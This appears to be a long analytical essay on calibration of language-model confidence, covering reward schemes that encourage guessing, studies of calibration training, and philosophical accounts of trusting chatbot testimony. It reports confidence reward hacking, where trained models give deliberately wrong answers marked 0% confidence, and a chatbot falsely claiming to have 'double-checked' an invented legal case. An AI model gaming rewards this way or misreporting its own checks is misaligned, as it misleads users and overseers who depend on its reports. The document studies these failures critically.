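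According to DeVilling, raters often choose a confident but slightly wrong answer over a hedged but accurate one. The paper offers only weak evidence for this, citing a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to doctors' replies. That study didn't assess accuracy separately, so it can't show that the evaluators preferred confidence to truth. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues support the claim better, since more confident wording made readers think an answer was more likely to be right. Raters who judge answers in the same way would pass a preference for confident wording on to the reward model.

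An automatic checker needs questions with known answers, such as maths problems. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write 32 answers to each question. In the usual version of this training, the checker gives 1 to each right answer and 0 to everything else. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If 8 of the 32 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets a push of +0.75, and each wrong answer or "I don't know" gets −0.25. If none is right, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

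### Why guessing pays

Under this scoring, an answer with chance *p* of being right scores *p* on average, and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever *p* is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason models still make things up. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a developer who wants to rank high on leaderboards has a reason to train models that guess.

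Kalai and colleagues show that after the first stage of training, a calibrated model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, will be at least about as high as the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A finished model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, but scoring that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else never rewards declining.

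Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). In the opening example, acting on an answer paid only when *p* was greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* was the cost of a mistake. Putting *t*/(1 − *t*) in place of *L* makes that limit exactly *t*, so answering pays only when the chance of being right is above the threshold. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs 3 and one of 90% needs 9. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.)

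### Calibration before and after training

A model that guesses on every question could still report its confidence accurately, such as by stating 5% when it has a 5% chance of being right. But scoring answers only as 1 or 0 doesn't reward accurate confidence, and calibration often gets worse.

The best-known case is GPT-4. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on the model, which compare the token probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice options with how often those options were right. The two matched closely before the feedback stage and much less closely after it.

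The way each stage scores a model helps explain this. In the first stage, a model loses points for probabilities that are systematically too high or too low, so training tends to remove such errors. In the second stage, a model earns a point for picking the right answer. Suppose option A has a 70% chance of being right and option B has a 30% chance. A model that picks A with probability *x* scores 0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*) on average, which is highest when *x* is 1. Training therefore pushes the token probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

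That explains the damage to token probabilities, but training can affect stated confidence differently. Tian and colleagues tested models after feedback training and found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probabilities. More recently, Damani and colleagues, Lee and Lee (*RL-ARC*, 2026), and Wang and colleagues each measured stated confidence before and after training with 1-or-0 scores. The models in the first two rows of the table trained on questions about a set of documents, and the others on maths.

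| Study and model | Accuracy after training, same subject | ECE, same subject | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B | 62% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.34 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.29 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama 8B | 59% | 0.63 → 0.35 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 67% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.34 → 0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.47 → 0.52 |

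These results differ from GPT-4's because the models' stated confidence was already far off before this training. On the subject they were trained on, their calibration error (ECE) mostly fell, but largely because they got more answers right. A model that always claims 100% confidence and is right 62% of the time has an ECE of 0.38, exactly OLMo 2's ECE after training. The other models' ECEs were within about 6 points of what they would have been if the models had always claimed 100%. On other subjects, the error rose in four cases out of five. Some of that rise came from lost accuracy, but in Lee and Lee's test of Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by only 4 points while the error rose by 14.

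The table is weak evidence about the models that most people use, because its five models are all small and the developers of the largest models don't rely on 1-or-0 scores alone. Feedback training also doesn't always ruin stated confidence. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models, which typically get a lot of training with automatic checkers, were much better calibrated than chat models when estimating ages at death.

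### A reward for accurate confidence

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fix the problem by changing the scoring. The researchers first tried the obvious method, training a small model with the penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*). They drew a new threshold *t* at random for each question and stated it in the prompt. The model learned to refuse more often, but at much the same rate whatever the threshold. It refused too much even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

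They blame the noise that the changing thresholds add to training. The size of the penalties probably matters too. The penalty is 99 at a threshold of 99% and grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite. A model that hasn't yet learned to take the threshold into account scores best by refusing to answer nearly every question.

Their second method keeps the same incentives but limits the scores. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 2*t* − 1, so answering still pays only when *p* is greater than *t*. The model no longer sees a threshold. It states a confidence *q*, and the scorer treats it as having answered at every threshold below *q* and declined at every threshold above. Let *z* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score over all thresholds is then 2*qz* − *q*², which is the same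 as

*R* = *z* − (*q* − *z*)².

Damani and colleagues had already proposed this reward by a different route, as a point for being right minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. The expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected reward is

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The model's expected score is highest, at *p*², when it states its true chance of being right, *q* = *p*. Since *p*² rises with *p*, an answer that is more likely to be right always has a higher expected score, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer that it can be surer about. But the reward for improvement is small on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected score under 1-or-0 scoring, but only 0.0075 under this rule.

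The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions about sets of documents. For some questions, they had removed a paragraph that the answer depended on. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer and a confidence figure. The researchers then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets of questions, including trivia, maths and science.

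| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the first stage | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On similar questions, the new reward lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. It also improved discrimination, which matters more to a user choosing between answers. After training for correctness alone, the model nearly always stated confidence between 90% and 100%, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

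The written analysis of possible mistakes improved calibration less than the new reward did. When the model trained only for correctness was asked to write this analysis, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

The average error on the other question sets was still 21 points. If answers given with 98% confidence are right 77% of the time, acting on them is worthwhile only when the harm from a mistake is less than about 3.3 times the benefit of a success. The averages also partly reflect luck, since the model that always claimed near-certainty looked well calibrated on one set of common-sense questions where all the models were right about 90% of the time.

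### Gaming the confidence reward

The balance between the two parts of the reward is delicate. A model trained on calibration alone can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

Adding a point for correctness prevents this only if the confidence penalty isn't too heavy. Suppose a developer multiplies the penalty by *k*. A model that reports honestly can expect

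*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *k* + *kp*).

With *k* = 2 the expected reward is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p*, the chance of being right, is below 50%. The model would then do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and state 0% confidence, for a reward of zero. The expected reward is never negative if *k* is 1 or less, so the version in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, with *k* = 1, has the heaviest penalty that doesn't encourage deliberate wrong answers.

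In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. To test whether it happens in practice, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards on document questions at three levels of difficulty. The logarithmic penalty in the table is another proper scoring rule, under which giving up earns a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

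| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness, Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness, double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness, logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

As the formula predicts, doubling the penalty reduced accuracy most on the hard questions, by more than half. Some models replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. But models don't always game the reward when they have an incentive to. On one set of maths problems, doubling the penalty made almost no difference, while on another it reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every level. The logarithmic penalty also did little harm when Damani and colleagues used it on a larger model.

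Some of the behavior Tan and colleagues count as hacking might suit a user who can't check answers. "Unknown, 0%" is an abstention, and someone who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one should ignore any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right anyway. A deliberately wrong answer marked 0% is worse, because some readers will overlook the figure. Both replies also hinder training, since a model that stops attempting hard questions can't get better at them.

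### The confidence habits a model starts with

A reward can act only on what a model writes during training. Wang and colleagues sampled the stated confidence of three small models before any calibration training and found that fewer than 5% of the figures were below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. They prove that how often a model already states a figure limits how strongly training can affect it. If a model states 30% once in 1,000 answers, a batch of 32 answers has only about a 3% chance of containing that figure, so the reward can seldom reinforce it.

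Calibration training can then lower the average error by changing how often the model gives each of a few high confidence figures, without making confidence depend much on the question. After training Qwen3-8B with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Wang and colleagues compared two sets of maths problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They also report that discrimination did not improve during training, which seems too pessimistic because in their main results the trained model has an AUROC of 0.82 on maths, against 0.72 for the starting model.

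Their solution was to first train the model to use a wider range of confidence levels. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer was right, or 0% if it was wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average across all its answers is still 60%. They then trained the model to imitate these targets, with equal numbers of examples at each confidence level, before applying the calibration reward.

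This extra stage cut the error left after calibration training from 0.14 to 0.09 on maths and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. Lee and Lee reached a similar error of 0.17 on other subjects by also asking the model how confident it was in its reasoning. Both are clear improvements, but stated confidence was still off by more than 15 points on average outside the subject of training.

### The "polite liar"

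DeVilling thinks the problem goes deeper than badly chosen scores. The argument borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is and cares only about the impression made. DeVilling applies this to training in four steps:

1. Raters reward answers that seem helpful, fluent and sure.
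2. Training makes a model produce whatever raters reward.
3. Truth has no place in that reward.
4. So a model's assertions are indifferent to truth, even though it has no intention to mislead anyone.

One example is a model that gives the exact time in Tokyo without access to a clock, then apologises when the user points this out. The title is a little misleading, since such a model is not a liar on Frankfurt's account.

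The third step is too strong. Raters do catch some mistakes, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on preferences reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in models' answers. Whether an answer is true therefore affects the reward somewhat, though less where raters can't check, which is also where users most need the answer to be true.

Indifference to truth also cannot explain the overconfidence of models trained with automatic checkers. The checkers' scores depend only on whether the answer is right, yet the models claimed near-certainty almost every time. Under 1-or-0 scoring, a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both get 0. A developer who followed DeVilling's advice to care more about truth by simply rewarding more right answers could make overconfidence worse.

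DeVilling is more convincing about wording. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on each of 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, but phrases every reply as "The answer is X". Its figures are perfectly calibrated, but anyone who reads only the sentences will be misled. The calibration rewards above score the number in the confidence field and not the wording of the answer, so a model could earn the full reward without wording its answers any less confidently.

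Written principles are another way to influence wording. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic guides training with a list of principles. DeVilling notes that these include truthfulness, but says that the preference data still favour helpfulness and harmlessness. Similarly, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that the company is working to reduce hallucinations, but that standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

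A principle changes a model only through the examples and scores that developers derive from it. Suppose a judge, either a person or another model, follows the principle of preferring answers that express the right amount of uncertainty. A judge who doesn't know the correct dose of a drug can see whether an answer about the dose hedges, but not whether it should. Scores from such a judge would teach the model to hedge more on right and wrong answers alike. To reward hedging only where it is warranted, the judge needs the correct answers or a record of how often the model is right on similar questions.

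### The credibility trap

Training a model to report its confidence might also make those reports worthless as evidence. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) describes a version of this problem, which he calls the credibility trap, in what AI systems say about their inner states, such as whether they are conscious. If developers train a system to deny being conscious, its denials may be only compliance. Claims of consciousness or expressions of uncertainty are suspect for the same reason if developers train the system to make them. Petruzella concludes that every way of training a system taints such testimony.

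Applied to confidence, the argument would go like this:

1. Training has shaped what the model says about its confidence.
2. So the model would say the same thing whether or not it was true.
3. So what it says is no evidence of how likely its answer is to be right.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. When the reward depends on how well each stated confidence matches whether the answer was right, training ties that confidence to the chance of being right. Adjusting a thermometer against known temperatures also shapes its readings, and it makes them better evidence. Nobody can train reports of consciousness this way, because there is no agreed outcome to compare them with.

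Petruzella observes that researchers treat statements like "I'm uncertain" as useful data but dismiss claims about experience. He suspects they do this for convenience, since taking claims about experience seriously might create moral obligations. Whatever the motive, the two kinds of statement do differ, because testers can check only statements about uncertainty against outcomes.

This reply works only if "I'm 90% sure" is read as a prediction about whether the answer is right. A good record shows that the figure predicts success, but it doesn't show that the figure describes anything inside the model. Someone who reads it as a sincere description of the model's inner state therefore faces the original problem again.

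Confidence reports can also mislead when developers train them in the wrong way. If raters reward confident wording without knowing whether an answer is right, a model may well sound confident because raters like it. Training confidence reports against whether answers were right on one subject doesn't guarantee much about their accuracy on another. Users can't tell from the wording which kind of training produced it. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the model that Damani and colleagues had trained only for correctness was right about 30% of the time when it stated 80–90% confidence.

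For some questions, no one can check the outcome in time. A model might state 90% confidence that a new drug will be safe over thirty years of use, but no one can compare that figure with the result until those years have passed. In the meantime, the only evidence for the figure is the model's record on other forecasts.

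## How trust in a trained model differs from trust in a person's word

A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel usually believes the answer without asking for a track record. If that is reasonable, the first premise of the argument against reliance looks too strict, because the traveller has no obvious way to tell this stranger's good answers from bad ones. Perhaps chatbot users can likewise believe what they read unless something seems wrong. Whether they can depends on why it is reasonable to believe the stranger, and philosophers disagree about that.

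### Why people may believe what they are told

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean any case of one person telling another that something is so. David Hume thought that people may believe testimony only because they have often found it to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* quotes him tracing this confidence to "our observation of the veracity of human testimony". Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces testimony to perception, memory and inference. In the modern version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a hearer needs positive reasons to think that the speaker's testimony is reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony.

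If hearers need reasons to think that people in general tell the truth, hardly anyone has them. Most people have personally checked very little of what they have heard about history or biology, and checking Alice's word against Bill's only raises the question of whether Bill is reliable. Elizabeth Fricker adds that testimony is too varied to have one level of reliability. Friends, for example, are probably very reliable about what music they like and less so about politics. She thinks adults need reasons to believe the particular speaker on the particular occasion, and should watch for signs that the speaker is untrustworthy. But a traveller who asks a stranger where a hotel is knows almost nothing about the stranger. One reply is that the situation can provide reasons, for example that people seldom have anything to gain by lying about such things.

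Thomas Reid, writing soon after Hume, took the opposite view, that people are naturally trusting and learn caution from experience. He pointed out that children believe what they are told before they have any experience to reason from. C. A. J. Coady and others defend a modern version, in which a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt.

Critics say this permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be written in English and reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The person who reads it has no evidence against the report, but also no reason to think the notebook is in English or that the aliens mean what it says. A person's first conversation with a chatbot is a little like this, because familiar words are coming from an unfamiliar source.

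According to a third account, the assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth. This assurance helps justify the hearer's belief without being evidence for it. The main objection comes from another of Lackey's cases. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears. She knows as much about your friend as you do, but your friend has assured only you. That assurance may give you more right to complain if the shop is shut, but it doesn't make the shop more likely to be open, so it is hard to see why your belief would be better justified than hers.

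For many chatbot users, the choice between these accounts makes little difference. Reductionists require reasons to think the chatbot is reliable, and the assurance view requires somebody to give the assurance. Even on the default view, the many users who have heard that chatbots make things up have grounds for doubt, so they can't trust a chatbot by default. But some users haven't heard this, and better models might one day remove the grounds for doubt. In those cases, it matters whether the default covers models at all.

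### Confidence as a commitment

Believing people by default would be riskier if they could sound sure and be wrong without consequences. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence as an expression of commitment*, propose that confident speakers commit themselves more strongly to what they say, and so risk more damage to their reputation if they are wrong. Their willingness to take that risk gives listeners a reason to believe them.

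A simple model shows when this works. Suppose sounding sure brings a speaker a benefit *B*, because more people follow the advice, and costs *C* in reputation if the advice is wrong. If the advice has probability *p* of being right, sounding sure pays on average only when *B* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > 1 − *B*/*C*.

A speaker gains *B* by sounding sure and loses *C* if the claim turns out to be wrong. If *C* is ten times *B*, speakers benefit on average from sounding sure only when they are more than 90% likely to be right, so listeners can learn something from a confident tone. If *C* is smaller than *B*, speakers benefit from sounding sure however likely they are to be wrong, and listeners learn nothing from it.

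Experiments suggest that people do trust others less for being confident and wrong. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues reported two in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In the first, as described by Jarrett in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness got a detail wrong, saying that a thief had left a room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no error, but less credible when there was.

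In the second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. At first, they found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible.

Vullioud and colleagues found the same reversal with advice. In three experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident adviser and an unconfident one. They were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but trusted the unconfident one more when the advice turned out to be bad. To test whether people simply turn against anyone whose bad advice they have followed, the researchers also had participants choose between advisers who differed in competence. Participants followed the more competent adviser, but when the advice proved wrong, that adviser lost less trust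 than one they had followed for sounding confident. Expressing confidence therefore seems to add to the loss of trust when advice is wrong.

Other experiments, by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, suggest that a speaker's credibility also depends on whether the speaker was justified in believing the claim. *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023) describes a witness who confidently names the wrong car passenger because the passenger has an identical twin. Another witness names the right passenger, but camera footage shows that the witness could not have seen the passenger's face. In the paper's experiments, confident speakers who were wrong regained trust when their evidence had been strong, and confident speakers who were right lost trust when their evidence had been weak. Speakers who want to keep their reputations therefore have a reason to get good evidence before they sound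 sure.

These experiments are better evidence that there is a penalty for overconfidence than of how large it is. Tenney's first experiment had only about 12 students for each version of the transcript, and Sah et al. (2013) point out that the witnesses were hypothetical. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the penalty depends on whether people express overconfidence in words or through their manner. Pozzi and Mazzarella note that gestures and posture are vaguer than words and so commit a speaker less. A chatbot that writes "I'm certain" is expressing confidence in words, which would probably bring a person the larger penalty.

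Speakers also suffer for a mistake only if hearers discover it. The traveller will soon know whether the hotel is three blocks away, but a patient who gets a slightly wrong dose may never find out. An expert whose mistakes nobody discovers therefore risks little by sounding sure, much like a chatbot.

A model's stated confidence can resemble a commitment in that it can predict what the model will do. In Kumaran's tests, it was a better predictor of whether a model would later withhold an answer than of whether the answer was right. But the model lost no reputation when it was wrong. The closest equivalent to that loss is a training reward that penalises misplaced confidence, but developers apply this penalty before the user's conversation starts, and only on questions whose answers they can check.

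### The argument from what graders can tell

In the following argument against trusting models by default, "graders" means anyone or anything that scores a model's answers in training, including people, other models and automatic checkers.

1. Default trust in people is reasonable because speakers normally say what they believe, have some ground for it and risk something if they are wrong.
2. A model gives the answer it does largely because graders rewarded answers of that kind.
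3. Rewards follow the truth only as far as graders can distinguish true answers from ones that merely look true.
4. Users most need help with questions where this is hard to do.
5. So default trust does not carry over to models.

One objection to the first premise is that people also say things to win approval. Van der Weele and Schwardmann report in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser* that people talk themselves into higher confidence when they can profit by persuading others, and that this makes them more persuasive. Such people may sincerely believe what they say and still be unreliable. The stranger who gives directions also risks very little, because the traveller will probably never see them again.

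These cases show that a speaker doesn't need all three supports. The stranger risks little but knows the street and has no reason to lie. A salesman may want a sale, but he also has a reputation to protect. The premise is still plausible if it says only that speakers usually have enough of the three. We would have little reason to believe someone by default if they had no grounds for their guess, didn't believe it and risked nothing by making it.

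The second premise is harder to defend. Models learn most of their facts in the first stage of training, from text by people, many of whom knew their subject. If a model gives 50 mg as the amount in a standard tablet, the likely explanation is that many reference works list that figure because it is correct.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, uses two conditions from the theory of testimony to judge when a model's output can be evidence of what it reports. The words must refer to the right thing, and that thing must help cause the output. An answer about a common drug seems to meet the causal condition, because the drug influences the output through reference works. Some philosophers deny that a chatbot's words can refer to things in the world, but Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, observes that they seldom explain why training on human text doesn't provide the necessary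 connection.

This causal connection doesn't put the model in the position of a knowledgeable author. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) concludes that a model trained on text inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". It predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than it preserves who said something or what evidence later counted against it. For example, a model might learn how leaflets describe doses but not retain that one leaflet was out of date. A pharmacist who tells a patient the dose may know about the newer leaflet, and the patient can ask. The causal connection is also weakest for facts that appear only once in the training text, which Kalai and colleagues expect models to get wrong most often.

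The second premise fits models' statements about themselves better than their statements about drugs. Šekrst finds that training a model to imitate example replies makes it describe itself as an AI by default, and that training on preferences then suppresses other self-descriptions. The resulting reports still change with the wording of the question, and they don't show that the model's internal state affects them.

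Šekrst writes mainly about claims to be conscious, but ChatGPT's claim to have "double-checked" *Varghese* has the same weakness, because no check took place that could have caused it. A confidence figure can be more reliable if developers have trained the model to produce it using answers known to be right or wrong. So a user may have more reason to believe a model's answer about tablets than its account of how it found that answer.

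The best objection to the rest of the argument is that experts and automatic checkers can judge answers that users can't. For example, a pharmacist can immediately spot a wrong dose that a patient would accept. The third premise is about what is hard for graders and the fourth is about what is hard for users, and these often differ.

Suppose a share *r* of a model's draft answers are right, and graders approve all of the right ones along with a share *m* of the wrong ones. The share of approved answers that are right is then

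*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*m*).

If 60% of the drafts are right and graders miss 5% of the wrong ones, about 97% of the approved answers are right. If they miss half, the figure is 75%, and if they miss all of them, it stays at 60%. The patient's ability to judge doses doesn't affect these figures. They show how much the accuracy of approved answers depends on the graders, but they don't precisely predict accuracy for users, who ask new questions that nobody has graded.

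The argument therefore works only for questions that are hard for the graders too. These include open research questions, long-range forecasts, and long pieces of professional work that would take an expert hours to check. They may also include requests for advice that depends on facts about the user's life, because a grader often can't tell whether those facts are complete.

On such questions, weak grading can do more harm than the formula suggests. Graders discourage mistakes that look wrong and let through mistakes that look right, so the remaining mistakes are the ones most likely to fool a user. This makes Fricker's advice to watch for signs of untrustworthiness less useful, because training has removed many of the signs without removing the mistakes. Reid thought that people have some natural sense of when to distrust a speaker, but any such sense would have developed around other people.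 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some psychological evidence suggests that people aren't very good at spotting false testimony even from one another, although other researchers dispute this.

A follower of Reid could reply that developers might train models to tell the truth, as people are naturally inclined to do. That may well be possible, but users would need evidence that a particular developer had succeeded, whereas in Reid's view a child needs no evidence before believing a parent.

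The argument's conclusion seems right, then, though for a somewhat different reason. Good graders can make a model very reliable on some kinds of question, but the fact that a model gave an answer doesn't guarantee that it had good graders for that kind of question. Users therefore need a reason to think that it did, or that its answers are accurate anyway. Such a reason may be easier to get for a model than for a stranger, because testers can ask a model thousands of questions.

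### Whether a chatbot's answer is testimony

Some philosophers think the difference is more basic, because a chatbot doesn't testify at all. Pritchard argues that an informant deserves the kind of trust people place in one another only if the informant believes what they say. Someone who learns that an informant lied will feel betrayed, even if the statement happened to be true. He thinks generative AI can't meet this condition because it doesn't understand what it writes and so can't believe it, which makes it more like a thermometer than a person who lies.

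Pritchard acknowledges that some researchers disagree about whether models understand. Smolin and Wilder found that a single inferred belief predicts many of a capable model's replies, which gives some support to the view that models do understand. But one of Pritchard's examples shows that the belief condition matters less to a user than it may seem.

Lackey describes a creationist teacher, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Stella. Stella teaches evolution accurately because it is her job, but her religious commitments keep her from believing it. Lackey uses the case to argue that pupils can learn something from a teacher who doesn't know it herself. Pritchard thinks the pupils would feel betrayed if they found out, but he also says that they "can and should rely on the information" she gives them. Her pupils may therefore rely on her even though she fails his condition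 for trust.

Stella's pupils can rely on her because textbooks and the duties of her job keep her lessons accurate. Similarly, a client can rely on the work of Pritchard's careless tax adviser because the adviser's boss regularly audits it. If models have no beliefs, a user needs to know what keeps their answers accurate, as textbooks and audits do in these cases. Stella's case also suggests that such safeguards may fail on unfamiliar questions. If a pupil asks about a new fossil that no textbook mentions, Stella's answer might come from her creationism or a guess. For much the same reason, a model's accurate answers to standard questions are weak evidence about its answers to unusual ones.

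Freiman (2024) argues in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that the usual theories of testimony are too centred on people. They assume that whoever testifies has intentions, is answerable to norms such as honesty and can be an object of trust. Fricker, for instance, calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", although she accepts that someone who discovers a machine is speaking can still have good grounds for believing the announcement.

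Freiman proposes a new category, AI-testimony, with three main conditions. The output must state or imply a claim, an AI must have generated it without direct human involvement, and the user must experience it much as they would a person's testimony. A recorded announcement fails the second condition, but a chatbot's answer can meet all three. The people and organisations behind the system are responsible for the truth of the claim, though Freiman admits that this responsibility is hard to assign when many of them have contributed.

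The category of AI-testimony describes how people use chatbots fairly well, but it doesn't help them decide when to rely on one. Under the formal definition, a user gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the output meets its conditions and the claim is true. Reliability isn't one of those conditions, so on a literal reading a patient would gain knowledge from a chatbot's lucky guess about a dose. Freiman probably means to describe a way of getting knowledge rather than to say exactly when it succeeds, in which case a user would still need to find out how often it does.

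Mallory accepts the traditional theories of meaning and their implication that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless. On many of these theories, words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate or follow social conventions, and chatbots do neither. Mallory argues that users are playing a game of make-believe in which the output has meaning. People can learn real facts through make-believe. For example, someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is by imagining Italy as a boot.

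An obvious objection to Mallory's theory is that Schwartz wasn't pretending when he relied on the fake cases for the brief. Mallory could reply that only the speaker is make-believe and that a user can really believe the content, just as people who picture Italy as a boot really believe that Crotone is where the arch would be. But this reply works only if the game matches the world. *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, discussing a similar view by Ruyant, notes that the same text can be correct in the game but false about the world. *Varghese* might have passed as a ruling in a game of inventing rulings, but it was useless in court. Mallory compares chatbots to scientific instruments and says that different chatbots deserve different levels of confidence. A user who accepts the theory therefore still needs to know how accurate the chatbot is.

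Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, place more weight on social norms. They think testimony is valuable because speakers who deceive people lose their reputation and the other benefits of being trusted, and generative AI is outside that system. They also mention a boy with chronic pain who saw 17 doctors before his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT and got the right diagnosis. All the doctors had reputations to protect, so the case shows that social norms don't guarantee a right answer and that an answer without them can be worth following up, though one success doesn't show how often ChatGPT is right.

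Craig's distinction between informants and mere sources of information has more practical consequences. Petruzella observes that people commonly treat chatbots as informants. They argue with chatbots, take retractions as meaningful and get frustrated by evasive answers, none of which they do with a thermometer. Someone who doubts a thermometer checks it against another one rather than asking whether it is honest.

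Schwartz treated ChatGPT as an informant when he asked it whether *Varghese* was real. A firm yes from an honest colleague would have given him reason to believe the case existed, because the colleague would know whether they had looked it up and would be putting their reputation behind the answer. A yes from a mere source is only as trustworthy as the source's record on similar questions. Users who treat a chatbot as a source can still ask for its reasons, but they would judge those reasons by checking them and wouldn't take the chatbot's willingness to give them as a sign of good faith.

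### Shared mistakes and unpaid costs

One difference between models and people is that a single model answers a great many people. This difference doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs or mean what they write. Suppose 1,000 patients each ask a different pharmacist the same question about a dose, and each pharmacist has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. About ten patients will get a wrong answer. If all 1,000 instead ask a model that is wrong on 1% of such questions and always gives the same answer to the same question, either all of them get a wrong answer or none of them do.

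Averaged over many questions, the risk to each patient is the same, but a second opinion from the same model is worth much less. If the pharmacists' mistakes were independent, two of them would both be wrong only once in 10,000 cases, while a patient who asks the model and then a friend who used the same model still faces a 1% risk. Pharmacists' mistakes aren't fully independent, since they may have learned from the same outdated textbook. But they share a mistake only by coincidence or through a common source, whereas users of the same model share its mistakes automatically. However, a developer who finds such a mistake may be able to correct it for every user at once.

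Another difference is who is penalized for a false assurance. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm, while ChatGPT had no licence or reputation of its own to lose. Developers can lose customers if their models are often wrong, which gives them a reason to improve accuracy. But this would make a model's confident tone informative only if customers noticed confident mistakes and punished them more than hedged ones. Many customers can't identify the mistakes, and each sees only a small part of the model's record. A jury that hears a witness contradict the evidence can discount the rest of the testimony, whereas a chatbot user usually doesn't know about the bad answers other users received.

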